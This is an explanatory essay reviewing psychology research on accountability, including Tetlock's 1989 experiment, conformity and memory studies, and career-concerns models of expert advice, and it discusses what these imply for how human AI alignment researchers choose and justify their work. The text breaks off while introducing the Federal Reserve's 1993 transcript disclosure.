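# Accountability and the quality of judgment: what the psychology experiments show, and what they imply for AI alignment researchers

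## What psychologists mean by accountability

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to explain and justify a judgment or an action to someone whose opinion matters. They call this person or group the audience, which could be a supervisor, an appeal court or a stranger in the next room. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run more than two hundred experiments on how this expectation affects people's thinking. In these experiments, people often move their stated view towards the audience's, look for objections to their view before anyone else can raise them, or put their effort into defending a position they have already taken.

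Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who did most to shape the field, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not benefit judgment, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people think more self-critically. Outside psychology, most public failures are followed by calls for accountability from people who assume that anyone who has to answer for a decision will decide better. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, examined such calls in a chapter on intelligence analysis, after the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq had found none. It warned that accountability is "no panacea" and that any reform of this kind would need controlled field trials.

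### A state of mind with several components

Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, reviewed the research on individuals at work and used the term "felt accountability", because accountability in their sense depends on what the person believes. A clerk who expects nobody to read her reports is not accountable in this sense, whatever the rules require. She is accountable if she believes, even wrongly, that an inspector is coming, that she may have to explain herself, and that some reward or penalty depends on the result. In laboratory experiments the stakes are very low. The worst a student volunteer can usually expect is a short, awkward conversation with a stranger, so the findings may not apply to people whose salaries depend on the outcome.

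Accountability has four components that tend to occur together in daily life: someone is watching (observation), others can trace the judgment to the person who made it (identifiability), someone will rate it as good or bad (evaluation), and the person will have to say why she made it (reason-giving). But they can also occur separately. A shopper under a security camera is observed but doesn't have to explain her choices. An examiner who marks numbered scripts evaluates people he cannot identify, and a penitent in a confessional gives reasons to a priest who is not supposed to know who is speaking.

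Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), tried to find out which component of accountability affects the grades students give their own essays. Undergraduates wrote a page on whether the United States should explore Mars, then graded it on qualities such as clarity, style and logic. Those who expected to defend their grades to an accomplished graduate student gave themselves an average of 6.31 on a scale of 1 to 9, while those promised anonymity gave themselves 6.82. That difference was right at the conventional limit of statistical significance, but a second experiment, with 82 students and an 11-point scale, found a much larger one (7.71 against 9.43).

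The third experiment, with 150 students, is the most informative because it added a group who would have to justify their grades in writing but would stay anonymous. These students gave themselves 7.94 on average, against 7.21 for those who had to face Becker and 8.27 for those who had to justify nothing. The difference between 7.94 and 8.27 was well within chance, which suggests that the need to give reasons was not what made people modest. In a fourth experiment, Sedikides and colleagues found that identifiable students were more modest because they expected to be evaluated, which turned their attention to their weaknesses as writers.

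So for self-grading, having to give reasons seems to add little when students are anonymous. But this was a rather weak test, because nearly half of the anonymous students who were asked about the instruction to justify their grades had missed it or not believed it. Of the 49 who answered that question afterwards, 21 said they did not need to justify their grades. Grading one's own essay also depends more on modesty than on reasoning, so the result may not carry over to tasks where preparing reasons could change the conclusion. None of the four experiments isolated the effect of being observed.

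### The usual experiment

Most of the evidence in this field comes from comparing volunteers who expect to answer for their views with volunteers who do not. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked people for their opinions on four political questions, including capital punishment. The experimenters told one group that their answers were confidential and untraceable, that researchers at another institution would analyse them, and that volunteers should mark their pages with a five-digit number of their own choosing instead of a name. They told other volunteers to expect to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a tape-recorded conversation. These volunteers later signed their names too. Sedikides and colleagues used almost the same script thirteen years later, including the five-digit number.

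The instructions do affect people. On seven-point scales, the accountable volunteers in the 1989 experiment reported being more nervous than the anonymous ones (4.30 against 3.11) and having more fun (3.93 against 3.15).

The anonymous group loses every component of accountability at once. Nobody can identify its members, and nobody will question them or judge them to their faces. If the two groups then think differently, we can't tell which component was responsible. Tetlock and colleagues discussed one version of this worry, that the tape recorder alone makes people self-conscious. They answered that every accountable volunteer heard about the recorder, yet accountable volunteers thought quite differently from one another, depending on what they knew about the other person and whether they had already taken a stand. This partly answers the worry, and it means that comparisons among accountable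 groups deserve more trust than the comparison with the anonymous group.

They also separated accountability from two similar things. One is caring more about the task. In earlier experiments, raising the importance of a judgment made people more overconfident, while accountability made them less so. The other is expecting to pass information on to somebody who knows nothing about the subject, which requires people to be clear but not to defend what they say against objections.

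Small changes in wording matter too. Drawing on a review of the experiments then in progress, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) pointed out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that a word or two can turn a polite request ("we ask that you explain") into a demand ("you will be required to explain"). "Justify your views" sounds like something a prosecutor would say, while "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sounds more like a curious colleague. Two experiments that both claim to study accountability can therefore put their volunteers in quite different social situations.

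### Four variables

Tetlock told Government Executive that accountability is a matter of "who must answer to whom for what under what ground rules", so whether accountability helps depends on these details. Four of the ground rules matter most for the experiments that follow.

The first is whether the person knows the audience's views. In the 1989 experiment, some accountable volunteers learned that their partner was a consistent liberal, some learned that the partner was a consistent conservative, and some learned nothing about the partner's views. People can easily please an audience whose views they know, but otherwise they have to prepare for questions from any side.

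Accountability also varies in its timing. Under pre-decisional accountability, people learn before they commit to a judgment that they will have to justify it. Under post-decisional accountability, they learn this only afterwards. A surgeon who knows before an operation that a panel will review her choice of procedure can still choose differently. If she hears about the panel the next day, she can only work on her explanation. In their review, Hall and colleagues treated timing and knowledge of the audience's views as the two main conditions that determine how accountability affects the complexity of people's thinking.

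Audiences also differ in what they judge. Under process accountability, the audience judges only how a person reached a decision, while under outcome accountability it judges only the result. An investor who did careful research and lost money does well by the process standard and badly by the outcome standard. Patil and colleagues noted that most real systems mix the two in shifting proportions.

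Finally, it matters whether the audience is informed enough to spot a bad argument, and whether it is legitimate, meaning that the person accepts its right to ask. The second essay experiment by Sedikides and colleagues comes close to testing this. Chris Becker was described to half of the students as a prize-winning doctoral candidate in logic and English composition, and to the other half as a high-school senior who was active in sports. Students graded themselves lower when the audience was the doctoral candidate (8.25 against 8.93), but accountability lowered the grades with either audience. The two descriptions differed in expertise, prestige and age, so the result does not show which of these the students responded to.

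Four variables with two settings each give sixteen kinds of accountability. The 1989 experiment varied two of them, which is more than many experiments do. It varied what people knew about the audience and whether they stated their position before or after setting out their thoughts.

### Integrative complexity

To test whether accountability changes how people think, Tetlock's experiments relied heavily on integrative complexity, a score from 1 to 7 that trained readers give to a piece of writing. The score reflects both differentiation, which is the number of distinct considerations the writer recognises, and integration, which is how well the writer connects them. Low scores mostly reflect differentiation, because a writer who recognises only one consideration has nothing to connect it to.

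Suppose the question is whether schools should ban phones. An answer that scores 1 might read: "Of course they should. Children are there to learn, and a phone is a distraction. I can't see why anybody would argue about it." An answer that scores 3 might read: "A ban would help most pupils to concentrate. On the other hand, some of them look after a sick parent and need to be within reach." The second writer sees two considerations but doesn't relate them. To score 5 she would have to do so, for instance by working out when the need to be within reach outweighs the distraction. In the 1989 experiment no answer scored 7. The two readers scored the answers fairly consistently, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

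Readers score the structure of an answer and ignore the position it supports, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better judgment. "The earth is round, and the photographs from orbit settle it" would score 1. An essay that found something to be said for both the round earth and the flat one would score 3, even though it would be worse. Tetlock and colleagues also could not have checked their volunteers' accuracy, because a question like capital punishment has no established correct answer.

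The score also depends partly on who is in the sample. The volunteers in the 1989 study were mostly liberal and listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Conservative thoughts often served as qualifications to a liberal argument, and qualifications raise the score. The number of conservative thoughts therefore correlated with complexity (0.34), while the number of liberal thoughts hardly did (0.07). A mostly conservative sample would probably show the reverse. A rise in integrative complexity is evidence that people considered more sides of a question, but testing whether this brought them closer to the truth requires a task with a known right answer.

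### Tetlock's programme and the 1999 review

Tetlock argued for studying accountability in a 1985 chapter, *Accountability: The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice*. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, an online summary of the chapter, he complained that research on judgment had virtually ignored the social setting in which people decide things. That research treated people as information processors and studied them alone in a laboratory, where they answered to nobody. Tetlock proposed viewing the decision maker as a politician with constituents to keep happy. This view assumes that people everywhere have to answer for their conduct, and that they generally want the approval and respect of those they answer to. He offered it as a complement to the older research programme and reported no new experiment in the chapter. He also expected the effects of accountability to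 vary a great deal. It could oppress people, threaten them, or make them more reflective, depending on the relationship and the person.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the evidence gathered by the end of the 1990s. They asked how different ground rules for accountability affect thoughts, feelings and action, and when accountability reduces cognitive biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. They also asked what goals accountable people pursue, and whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. That last question is hard to test, because a volunteer who writes a balanced paragraph for a stranger may have become more balanced or may only want to appear so. In *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) proposed a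 framework of several factors for predicting how accountability will affect biases.

Research on accountability began as the work of rather few people. Hall and colleagues recalled that a 1998 search of the management and psychology journals turned up fewer than 50 references, about half of them from five researchers and their colleagues. The literature has since grown, and a systematic review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, covers 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016.

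### Why alignment research is a case of interest

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. They choose among very different problems. Some study the internal workings of trained models, some look for ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and some work on mathematical theories of ideal agents. They have to explain their choice to funders in grant applications, and often to readers of public forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, who can reply with objections. They may not know for years whether they chose well, especially when the work is meant for systems that nobody has built yet. Until then, much of their feedback is the audience's reaction, so it is important to know how anticipating that reaction affects their thinking. The volunteers in the experiments above were not alignment researchers,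 and they gave opinions on the death penalty or graded essays about Mars, so applying the results to alignment research is an extrapolation.

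## Three responses to accountability in one experiment

By the mid-1980s, the experiments on accountability seemed to contradict one another. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to their own side found it harder to compromise, probably because they expected that side to want toughness. Volunteers who had to justify their impressions of other people paid more attention to the evidence and were more willing to revise their first impressions. But decision makers who answered to a sceptical board put more resources into a policy that was already failing. Tetlock thought all these results could be right, because the participants faced different situations. In his 1985 chapter he proposed the social contingency model, which predicts how people respond to accountability based on whether they have already taken a position and whether they know what the audience thinks. In 1989, Tetlock and colleagues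 tested the model's predictions together in one experiment.

### The model as a decision procedure

Tetlock assumed that people want to keep their audience's approval but would rather not think hard to do so. Psychologists call people who save mental effort this way "cognitive misers". Suppose an engineer has to tell a city council whether to build a bridge or a tunnel. Her response depends first on whether she has already committed herself. If she told a newspaper last month that the city needs a bridge, switching to the tunnel would make her look as if she had no convictions. The model therefore predicts defensive bolstering, which means she will put most of her effort into justifying the bridge and rebutting its critics.

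If she hasn't taken a position yet, the prediction depends on whether she knows what the council wants. If she knows it wants a tunnel, she can recommend a tunnel and save herself the trouble of comparing the two. Tetlock called this the acceptability heuristic, which leads people to conform by adopting the position their audience will obviously accept.

If she doesn't know what the council wants, she can't just adopt its view. One councillor might object to the cost of a tunnel and another to the look of a bridge, so she has to think through both objections before she speaks. The model predicts this pre-emptive self-criticism only when people don't know their audience's view and haven't already stated their own.

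So an audience that wants careful thought should keep its opinion to itself. According to Psych Safety, the 1985 chapter singled out one such arrangement as worth investigating, Alexander George's "multiple advocacy", in which people from different parts of an organisation argue for different options in a structured debate while the top leaders keep their views hidden. Tetlock later told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that people also need to respect the audience they answer to. The 1989 experiment did not test whether such respect matters.

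One of Tetlock's 1983 experiments had already given some evidence about uncommitted people. Volunteers who knew their audience's politics shifted their own views towards the audience's, but did not think in more complex ways. Volunteers who didn't know the audience's politics thought in more complex ways and kept their views. The 1989 experiment added commitment to the design.

### What the volunteers had to do

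Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 volunteers to eight conditions, with about 40 people in each. All of the volunteers gave their views on four policies:

- affirmative action quotas, which guarantee a percentage of university places or jobs to people from certain minorities;
- tuition at the University of California, which then charged students for services such as health care but not for teaching;
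- a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons;
- capital punishment for especially brutal crimes.

About a quarter of the volunteers were anonymous, and the others expected to justify their opinions to a partner who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. The liberal partner supported affirmative action and the freeze but opposed tuition and the death penalty. The conservative partner took the opposite stand on every issue.

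All the volunteers had five minutes to write down their thoughts and feelings about each issue. They also rated each policy on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, and bad to good), and the experimenters averaged these ratings into one attitude score. Half of the volunteers wrote first and half rated first. The ratings served as the commitment, because the accountable volunteers knew that their partner would see the ratings and discuss them in the conversation.

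The experimenters promised to keep the written thoughts confidential, even for volunteers who expected a conversation. This matters for judging whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say. If a volunteer writes more balanced thoughts even though she expects her partner never to read them, her thinking has probably changed. But she might be rehearsing what she will say.

In both task orders, the accountable volunteers heard about the conversation before they gave any answer, so all of them were under pre-decisional rather than post-decisional accountability. The task order, which is easy to confuse with that distinction, determined whether they did their writing before or after they committed themselves. The experiment therefore tests how people prepare to defend a position they took knowing that they would have to defend it, which is a milder situation than learning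 about an inquiry after the decision.

Two readers scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity. One of them did not know the hypotheses or which condition a page came from, and the experimenters used that reader's score whenever the two disagreed. For each issue, the experimenters also calculated a balance index, which was the share of a volunteer's thoughts that fell on the side with more thoughts. A volunteer who listed three liberal thoughts and one conservative thought would get 0.75, and one whose thoughts were all on one side would get 1.

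### When complexity rose and when it fell

These are the mean scores Tetlock and colleagues reported, averaged over the four issues. Both measures run from 1 to 7, and a higher attitude score means a more liberal attitude.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, attitudes first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, attitudes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
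| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The evidence for pre-emptive self-criticism comes from the volunteers who wrote their thoughts first, for a partner whose views they didn't know. They wrote in more complex ways than any other group, scoring 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the anonymous volunteers who also wrote first. That difference was far larger than chance would explain. It was statistically significant on three of the four issues and ran in the same direction on the fourth, tuition.

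They could perhaps have protected themselves with less effort by moving to the middle of the scale, where they would be fairly close to any partner. Tetlock and colleagues had considered this possibility in advance. This group's average attitude was 4.68, hardly different from the anonymous group's 4.80, so there is little sign of a general move to the middle. Some participants may still have moved, because a liberal who moves right and a conservative who moves left cancel each other out in the average.

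When volunteers rated the policies first, the unknown audience had the opposite effect. These volunteers scored only 1.39 for complexity, although they had received essentially the same instructions as the group that scored 2.05. Tiredness or boredom after the first task can't easily explain this, because the anonymous volunteers did the tasks in the same order and scored 1.64. The strongest result in the experiment is therefore that accountability raised complexity before volunteers had committed themselves and lowered it afterwards.

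Complexity also fell after commitment for volunteers with a liberal partner (1.32) and for those with a conservative one (1.47). The evidence for the drop with a conservative partner is weaker than the paper suggests. Tetlock and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.05, but the test statistic they gave corresponds to about 0.10 on the usual two-sided test.

The content of the thoughts also suggests bolstering. Most volunteers leaned liberal, and those who rated the policies first listed an average of 2.16 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.72 among those who wrote first. Their thoughts also matched their attitudes more closely, with a correlation between liberal thoughts and liberal attitudes of 0.74, compared with 0.60 among those who wrote first.

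The balance index mostly agrees with the complexity scores, with one exception. Among volunteers who wrote first, those with a conservative partner had an index of 0.74, almost the same as those with an unknown partner (0.75) and lower than the anonymous group (0.82). By this measure, a known audience produced thoughts as mixed as an unknown one did, which the model didn't predict. This is probably because liberals who imagine talking to a conservative add some conservative thoughts to their own liberal ones. Compared with the anonymous group, the volunteers with a conservative partner listed more conservative thoughts (0.93 against 0.78) and fewer liberal ones (1.49 against 1.75).

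### Conformity needed some thought

Volunteers conformed in their attitude scores only when they wrote before rating the policies. Their average attitude was 5.49 with a liberal partner, 0.69 points more liberal than the anonymous group, and 4.37 with a conservative partner, 0.43 points more conservative. When volunteers rated the policies first, the averages for the four audiences ranged from 4.50 to 4.71, and these differences were well within what chance could produce.

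This is a problem for the acceptability heuristic. When the volunteers in the second group marked the scales, they knew who their partner was and had not yet committed to anything. According to the model, they should have conformed quickly and easily. If conforming were a reflex, a few minutes of writing beforehand would have made no difference.

Tetlock and colleagues had described an alternative before they gave their results. A person who expects to talk to a conservative may try to imagine how a conservative thinks about the issue. Conservative arguments then come to mind more easily and affect her answer when she asks herself what she believes. On this account, she needs time to think before she can conform. The written thoughts fit this account. Volunteers who wrote first for a liberal partner listed 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones per issue, compared with 1.75 and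 0.78 in the anonymous group. When Tetlock and colleagues adjusted statistically for the thoughts people listed, the effect of the audience on attitudes shrank but did not disappear. Some of the shift in attitudes may therefore have been simple accommodation, or the lists may have missed some of what people were thinking.

The idea that careful thought could lead to conformity is consistent with other research on persuasion. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) distinguished quick processing of information, which relies on rules of thumb, from slower, systematic processing, and held that the wish to make a good impression can bias either. In the 1989 experiment, the thoughts of the volunteers who moved towards a liberal partner were hardly more complex than those of the anonymous group (1.66 against 1.56). These volunteers seem to have thought about their partner's side of the question without becoming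 more critical of it.

But the experiment can't show that the thinking was necessary, because volunteers who wrote first also had more time to take in what they had heard about their partner. A version in which people waited a few minutes, or wrote about something else, before rating the policies would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Private commitment alone did not simplify thought

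People's thinking became simpler only when they had taken a position and also expected to defend it. The anonymous volunteers' thinking was no less complex after they had rated the policies (1.64) than before (1.56). This went against another of the model's predictions, that taking a position would simplify people's thinking even if nobody could hold them to it, because people like to feel consistent, and that accountability would add to this effect.

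The anonymous volunteers listed more liberal thoughts after rating the policies than before (2.26 against 1.75) and almost as many conservative thoughts (0.71 against 0.78). They seem to have found more support for their position without dropping their qualifications, although Tetlock and colleagues did not test this group's thoughts separately.

Tetlock and colleagues offered two explanations for the effect of accountability on committed people. People who expect a conversation may become more aware of contradictions in their own thinking and try to remove them. Or they may be preparing arguments that will make their position look sound. The researchers regarded these explanations as complementary, and the data don't distinguish between them. The anonymous commitment was also very slight, since a few marks on an untraceable form give a person little to be consistent with. A private decision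 that she had spent money or years of work on might simplify her thinking even without an audience.

### How far the results go

None of the four questions had a correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the more complex thinkers judged better. The National Academies found that in experiments where errors could be measured, accountability sometimes improved judgment and sometimes harmed it.

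The changes in complexity were also small on the readers' scale, where the highest mean was 2.05 out of 7. If every answer had scored either 1, for a single consideration, or 3, for two considerations left unconnected, a mean of 1.56 would mean that 28% of the answers recognised a second consideration, and a mean of 2.05 would mean that about 53% did. This is a large effect compared with the normal variation between people, at roughly 0.9 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistic. Self-critical volunteers noticed a second consideration more often, but they were typically still a long way from weighing the two against each other.

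The volunteers' politics limit the results too. Most of them were liberal, so moving toward a conservative partner's views was a bigger concession than moving toward a liberal partner's, and Tetlock and colleagues thought the liberal atmosphere probably made people less willing to move to the right. That atmosphere may also have affected who was self-critical. Among volunteers with a liberal partner, those with more conservative views wrote in somewhat more complex ways (a correlation of 0.24). Among those with a conservative partner, political views were not related to complexity in this way. Tetlock and colleagues attributed this pattern to the study's mostly liberal surroundings rather than to a difference in how liberals and conservatives think. A sample with more conservatives might give a different pattern.

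Individual differences mattered less than the researchers had expected. Dogmatic people's writing was less complex overall, but they were no more likely than others to respond to accountability by bolstering. Socially anxious people reacted more strongly in two of the conditions. Their writing was more complex when they wrote for an unknown partner before committing themselves, and less complex when they had already committed themselves and faced a conservative. These two findings need some caution because the paper describes the effects as opposite but prints a negative correlation for both. Most of the other predictions about personality failed.

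In a later experiment, *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, Ploger (2018) found no reliable difference in integrative complexity between accountable and anonymous students. Ploger asked 185 undergraduates for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. The accountable students expected to explain their views to a person whose opinions they didn't know. Significantly more of them dropped out, which makes the comparison hard to interpret, since those who stayed may have been the ones who felt least pressure. An undergraduate thesis like this can't overturn the rise in complexity found in 1989, but it is a reason not to assume that accountability always has that effect.

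### Mixed responses and ways out

Tetlock and colleagues pointed out that the three responses can also occur together. Someone who doesn't know the audience's views might guess them and move towards them while also preparing for objections, and end up with a complex position somewhere in the middle. Someone who does know the audience's views might move towards them in public and come to accept part of them in private. The model is therefore better at predicting which response will dominate than at sorting people into three groups.

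It also leaves out audiences that disagree with each other. Green (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied this case with arguments about free trade. Some volunteers read strong arguments on both sides, while others read strong arguments on one side and weak ones on the other. Each volunteer then expected to stay anonymous, to justify their views to supporters of free trade, or to justify them to both supporters and opponents. Thinking was most complex among those who had read strong arguments on both sides and had to answer to both audiences. They knew what each audience thought, but they couldn't simply copy its view because no single position would have pleased both. This suggests that accountability can make people think harder even when they know the audience's views, provided that the audience is divided and the arguments on each side are good.

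Volunteers in that study also tried to avoid answering to anyone, by passing the decision to someone else, putting it off or leaving the situation. They were willing to put more time and energy into escaping when the audiences contradicted each other. This avoidance and the dropouts in Ploger's experiment suggest a fourth response that the original model doesn't include. It could hardly have appeared in the 1989 experiment, because volunteers there had to write something and mark every scale.

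In the laboratory, an experimenter can tell the responses apart because she controls what people know about the audience and when they commit to a position. Tetlock told Beck that the responses become "much blurrier" outside the laboratory. A politician who moves towards the voters' view may be a coward or may be doing what they elected her to do, and one who keeps defending an old policy may be rigid or principled. A politician who openly considers objections to her own view may seem thoughtful to her supporters and a flip-flopper to her opponents.

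## Conforming to an audience whose views are known

Someone who moves towards her audience's view may have changed her mind, or she may have changed only what she says. If she has changed only what she says, a colleague could still learn her own judgment by asking her in confidence. That won't work if she has come to believe what the audience believes.

### Lip service and belief

Tetlock's 1983 experiment on known and unknown audiences could not show whether volunteers who moved towards, say, a liberal partner's views believed what they reported, because the rating scale would show the same shift either way. The one hint was that, as Tetlock and colleagues later recalled, volunteers who resisted moving towards their audience thought in more complex ways than those who moved. One would expect this if conforming is a way to avoid thinking, but the resisters also expected an argument, so they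 had more to prepare for.

One way to distinguish lip service from belief is to remove the audience. Cialdini, Levy and colleagues (1973), in *Attitudinal Politics*, led students to expect a discussion with someone who disagreed with them. The students moved to more moderate positions, then moved back when the experimenters called off the discussion. This looks like lip service, since students who had changed their minds would have had no reason to move back. But they may have sincerely considered the other side for a few minutes and lost interest once they no longer needed to.

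Other experiments have found changes that outlast the conversation. In the "saying is believing" experiments, which Higgins and Rholes began in 1978, a volunteer reads about a man whose behaviour could be called either "persistent" or "stubborn". She then describes him, without naming him, to somebody who supposedly knows him and has to guess who he is. She is told whether the listener likes or dislikes the man, and she usually describes him favourably or unfavourably to match. When the experimenters later ask her to recall the original text as accurately as she can, her memory of it tends to match what she told the listener.

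Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues (2010), in *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory*, asked whether this happens only because people read the text with the listener already in mind. In a pilot study, 37 volunteers learned the listener's attitude only after reading the text. Their descriptions for the two kinds of listener still differed by about 1.5 standard deviations, and their later memories by about 1.2, both very large effects. The memories depended on what people had written, and knowing the listener's attitude did not by itself account for them.

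The main experiments suggest that adapting a message to a listener changes the speaker's own memory only when it is done for certain reasons. Kopietz and colleagues asked 156 students in Bielefeld to describe a man called Michael, and told half of them to match the listener's attitude. The other half adapted their descriptions without being told to, and only in that group did memory shift. An earlier experiment also found no shift when people adapted their message to earn a reward or to be polite. In a second experiment, Kopietz and colleagues gave students false feedback about how well they judged people. Only those whose feedback left them in need of reassurance adapted their message, and they ended up with a confident view of the man and a memory of him that fit that view.

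So people who knowingly flatter an audience seem to keep an accurate memory of the facts, while people who are unsure and look to the audience for guidance may lose it. The unsure people are harder to help, because they now feel certain and don't realize they have given anything up. Experts who work with ambiguous evidence will often be in this position.

These experiments are limited as evidence about accountability because nobody asked the students to justify anything, and recalling a stranger's behaviour about ten minutes after describing it is different from forming a considered opinion on policy. But the 1989 experiment also suggests that conforming can change what people think, since the thoughts they listed in confidence explained part of the shift in their attitudes. Some conformity is lip service and some is a real change of mind, and the experiments suggest that uncertainty makes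 a real change more likely.

### Conforming to a way of deciding

People can conform to an audience that has no opinion on the question at hand if they know it prefers a certain kind of reasoning. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied this with professional staff from several advertising agencies. Account service and research staff usually answer to supervisors who like numbers, while creative staff answer to supervisors who trust empathy and personal judgment.

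In a simulated meeting, the staff privately judged 12 advertisements. They then received research data and predicted, as a number, how much consumers would like each one. Only some expected to justify their predictions, and some received more informative research than others. Brown could use each person's 12 predictions to estimate how much weight that person gave to the research and how much to their own earlier judgment.

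Account and research staff who were accountable for their predictions gave the research more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did, while accountable creative staff gave it less. Brown called this tendency to favour one's own constituency's way of making decisions "policy bolstering". Accountability widened the difference between the two groups even though everyone was looking at the same kind of advertisement. In a real meeting, that would make agreement harder to reach.

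Accountability had a clear benefit in that accountable staff paid close attention to the research and relied more on their own judgment when the research was uninformative. But it also made people more confident whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas in the laboratory it reduced overconfidence. This is worrying because a manager has no reason to trust a confident prediction more just because the person making it had to justify it.

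Brown couldn't assign people to departments at random, so the two groups may have differed in training and temperament as well as in whom they answered to. A copywriter who must defend a prediction may rely on what she is good at, whatever her supervisor prefers. Either way, a group can't assume that making each member justify a conclusion will lead them to converge on the best method.

### When people resist

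Quinn and Schlenker (2002) argued in *Can Accountability Produce Independence?* that whether people conform to an audience's known views depends on their goals. They prompted some volunteers to think about being accurate and others to think about getting along with people, and told both groups what others preferred. Accountable volunteers who had been prompted to think about accuracy decided more independently. On this view, accountability makes people pursue their existing goal more carefully, so they conform when that goal is to be liked.

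This seems to conflict with the memory experiments, where people who wanted certainty were the ones who absorbed the audience's view. The results may differ because of what the audience appeared to know. The listener in the memory experiments supposedly knew the man in the text, so a student who wanted to be right had some reason to adopt the listener's opinion. Wanting to be accurate protects people much less from an audience that seems well informed than from one they have reason to think mistaken.

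A divided audience can also prevent simple conformity, but Green's experiment on free trade suggested that it can make people look for ways to avoid the decision. An organisation that wants a careful compromise would therefore need good advocates on both sides and no easy way to pass the decision on. Brown's advertising staff instead each answered mainly to one department. If they had expected to justify their predictions to both, they would probably have had to take the research and personal judgment equally seriously.

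Some people always have to answer to divided audiences. Tetlock told Government Executive that a political leader whose speeches are full of words like "however" and "although" is probably comfortable in a "pluralistic accountability universe". He was talking about rhetoric, though, and a leader can learn to say "although" without conceding anything to opponents.

### Why a rational expert may conform

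Even experts who aren't trying to save effort or be liked may conform if their careers depend on what people think of their ability. Economists call this motive "career concerns". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, reviewed the theory before testing it on the US Federal Reserve. One starting point for the theory is Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model, in which advisers who are unsure of their own skill tend to copy one another because each wants to avoid being the only one who is wrong.

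A small example shows how this can happen with a single expert. Suppose the world is in one of two states, A or B, and everyone agrees that A has a 70% chance. Half of all experts are good, meaning their evidence always points to the true state. The other half are poor, and their evidence is no better than a coin toss. No expert knows which kind she is. After seeing her evidence, she tells an audience either "A" or "B", and she wants the audience to think she is good.

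Suppose an expert's evidence points to B. Expert evidence is right 75% of the time on average, since half of the experts are always right and the other half are right half of the time. The chance that the state is B and her evidence points to B is 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. The chance that the state is A and her evidence points to B is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. She should therefore put the probability of B at 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.175) = 0.5625. Since B is now more likely than A, an honest expert would report B.

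Whether she does so depends on what the audience will find out. Suppose that it takes every report as honest and never learns the true state. Good experts would say A 70% of the time, because that is how often A is true, while poor experts would say A 50% of the time. The audience can then work out how likely she is to be good:

- If she says A, the probability is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25) = 0.583.
- If she says B, the probability is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.25) = 0.375.

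The expert gains by saying A, even though she believes B. The audience reasonably thinks less of an expert who says B, because poor experts give that surprising answer more often than good ones and the audience has nothing else to judge her by.

Now suppose the audience later learns whether the expert was right. An expert who was wrong must be poor, and one who was right has a two-thirds chance of being good. Our expert thinks B has a 0.5625 chance of being right, so honestly saying B gives her a higher expected reputation (0.5625 × 2/3 = 0.375) than saying A (0.4375 × 2/3 = 0.292).

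In most real cases, the truth comes out only some of the time. Suppose she cares about her average reputation. Saying B gives her 0.375, while saying A gives her 0.292 if the truth comes out and 0.583 if it doesn't. The two choices are equally good when the truth has about a 71% chance of coming out. Below that, she does better by conforming, so an occasional check on her forecasts would not be enough to keep her honest.

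The problem remains even if the audience realises that experts say A whatever their evidence shows. The audience then learns nothing from hearing "A" and still gives the expert a 0.5 chance of being good. If she says B and the audience concludes that her evidence pointed to B, it gives her only a 0.375 chance, so she still does better by saying A.

With one expert, the loss is small. An audience would be right 75% of the time if it followed an honest expert's reports, and 70% of the time if it got no information and assumed A. The loss grows with the number of experts. Out of a hundred honest experts, about 75 would name the true state, so the majority would almost always be right. A hundred conformists would all say A, and would be wrong the 30% of the time that the state was B.

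This example illustrates a general distinction that Prat (2005) drew in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*. Showing an audience the consequences of an expert's advice encourages her to use her evidence, but showing it the advice itself can encourage her to say what people expect a good expert to say. The two kinds of transparency are easy to confuse because both look like ways to hold experts to account.

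The prediction depends on experts not knowing how good they are. In models by Prendergast and Stole (1996) and Levy (2004), experts do know, and some take unexpected positions to look clever. According to Hansen and colleagues, later work found that experts who know little about their own ability conform, while those who know it well may exaggerate. The theory also predicts that people new to a job will respond most to being watched, because observers have not yet made up their minds about them. Hansen and colleagues cite a study that fits this prediction, in which stock analysts with less than three years' experience strayed less from the consensus forecast.

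### The Federal Reserve before and after 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, has given economists an unusually good chance to test these ideas. It consists of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks. It meets eight times a year, and Alan Greenspan chaired it from 1987 to 2006. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan revealed that the staff had typed up the recordings and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, and later extended this policy to future meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

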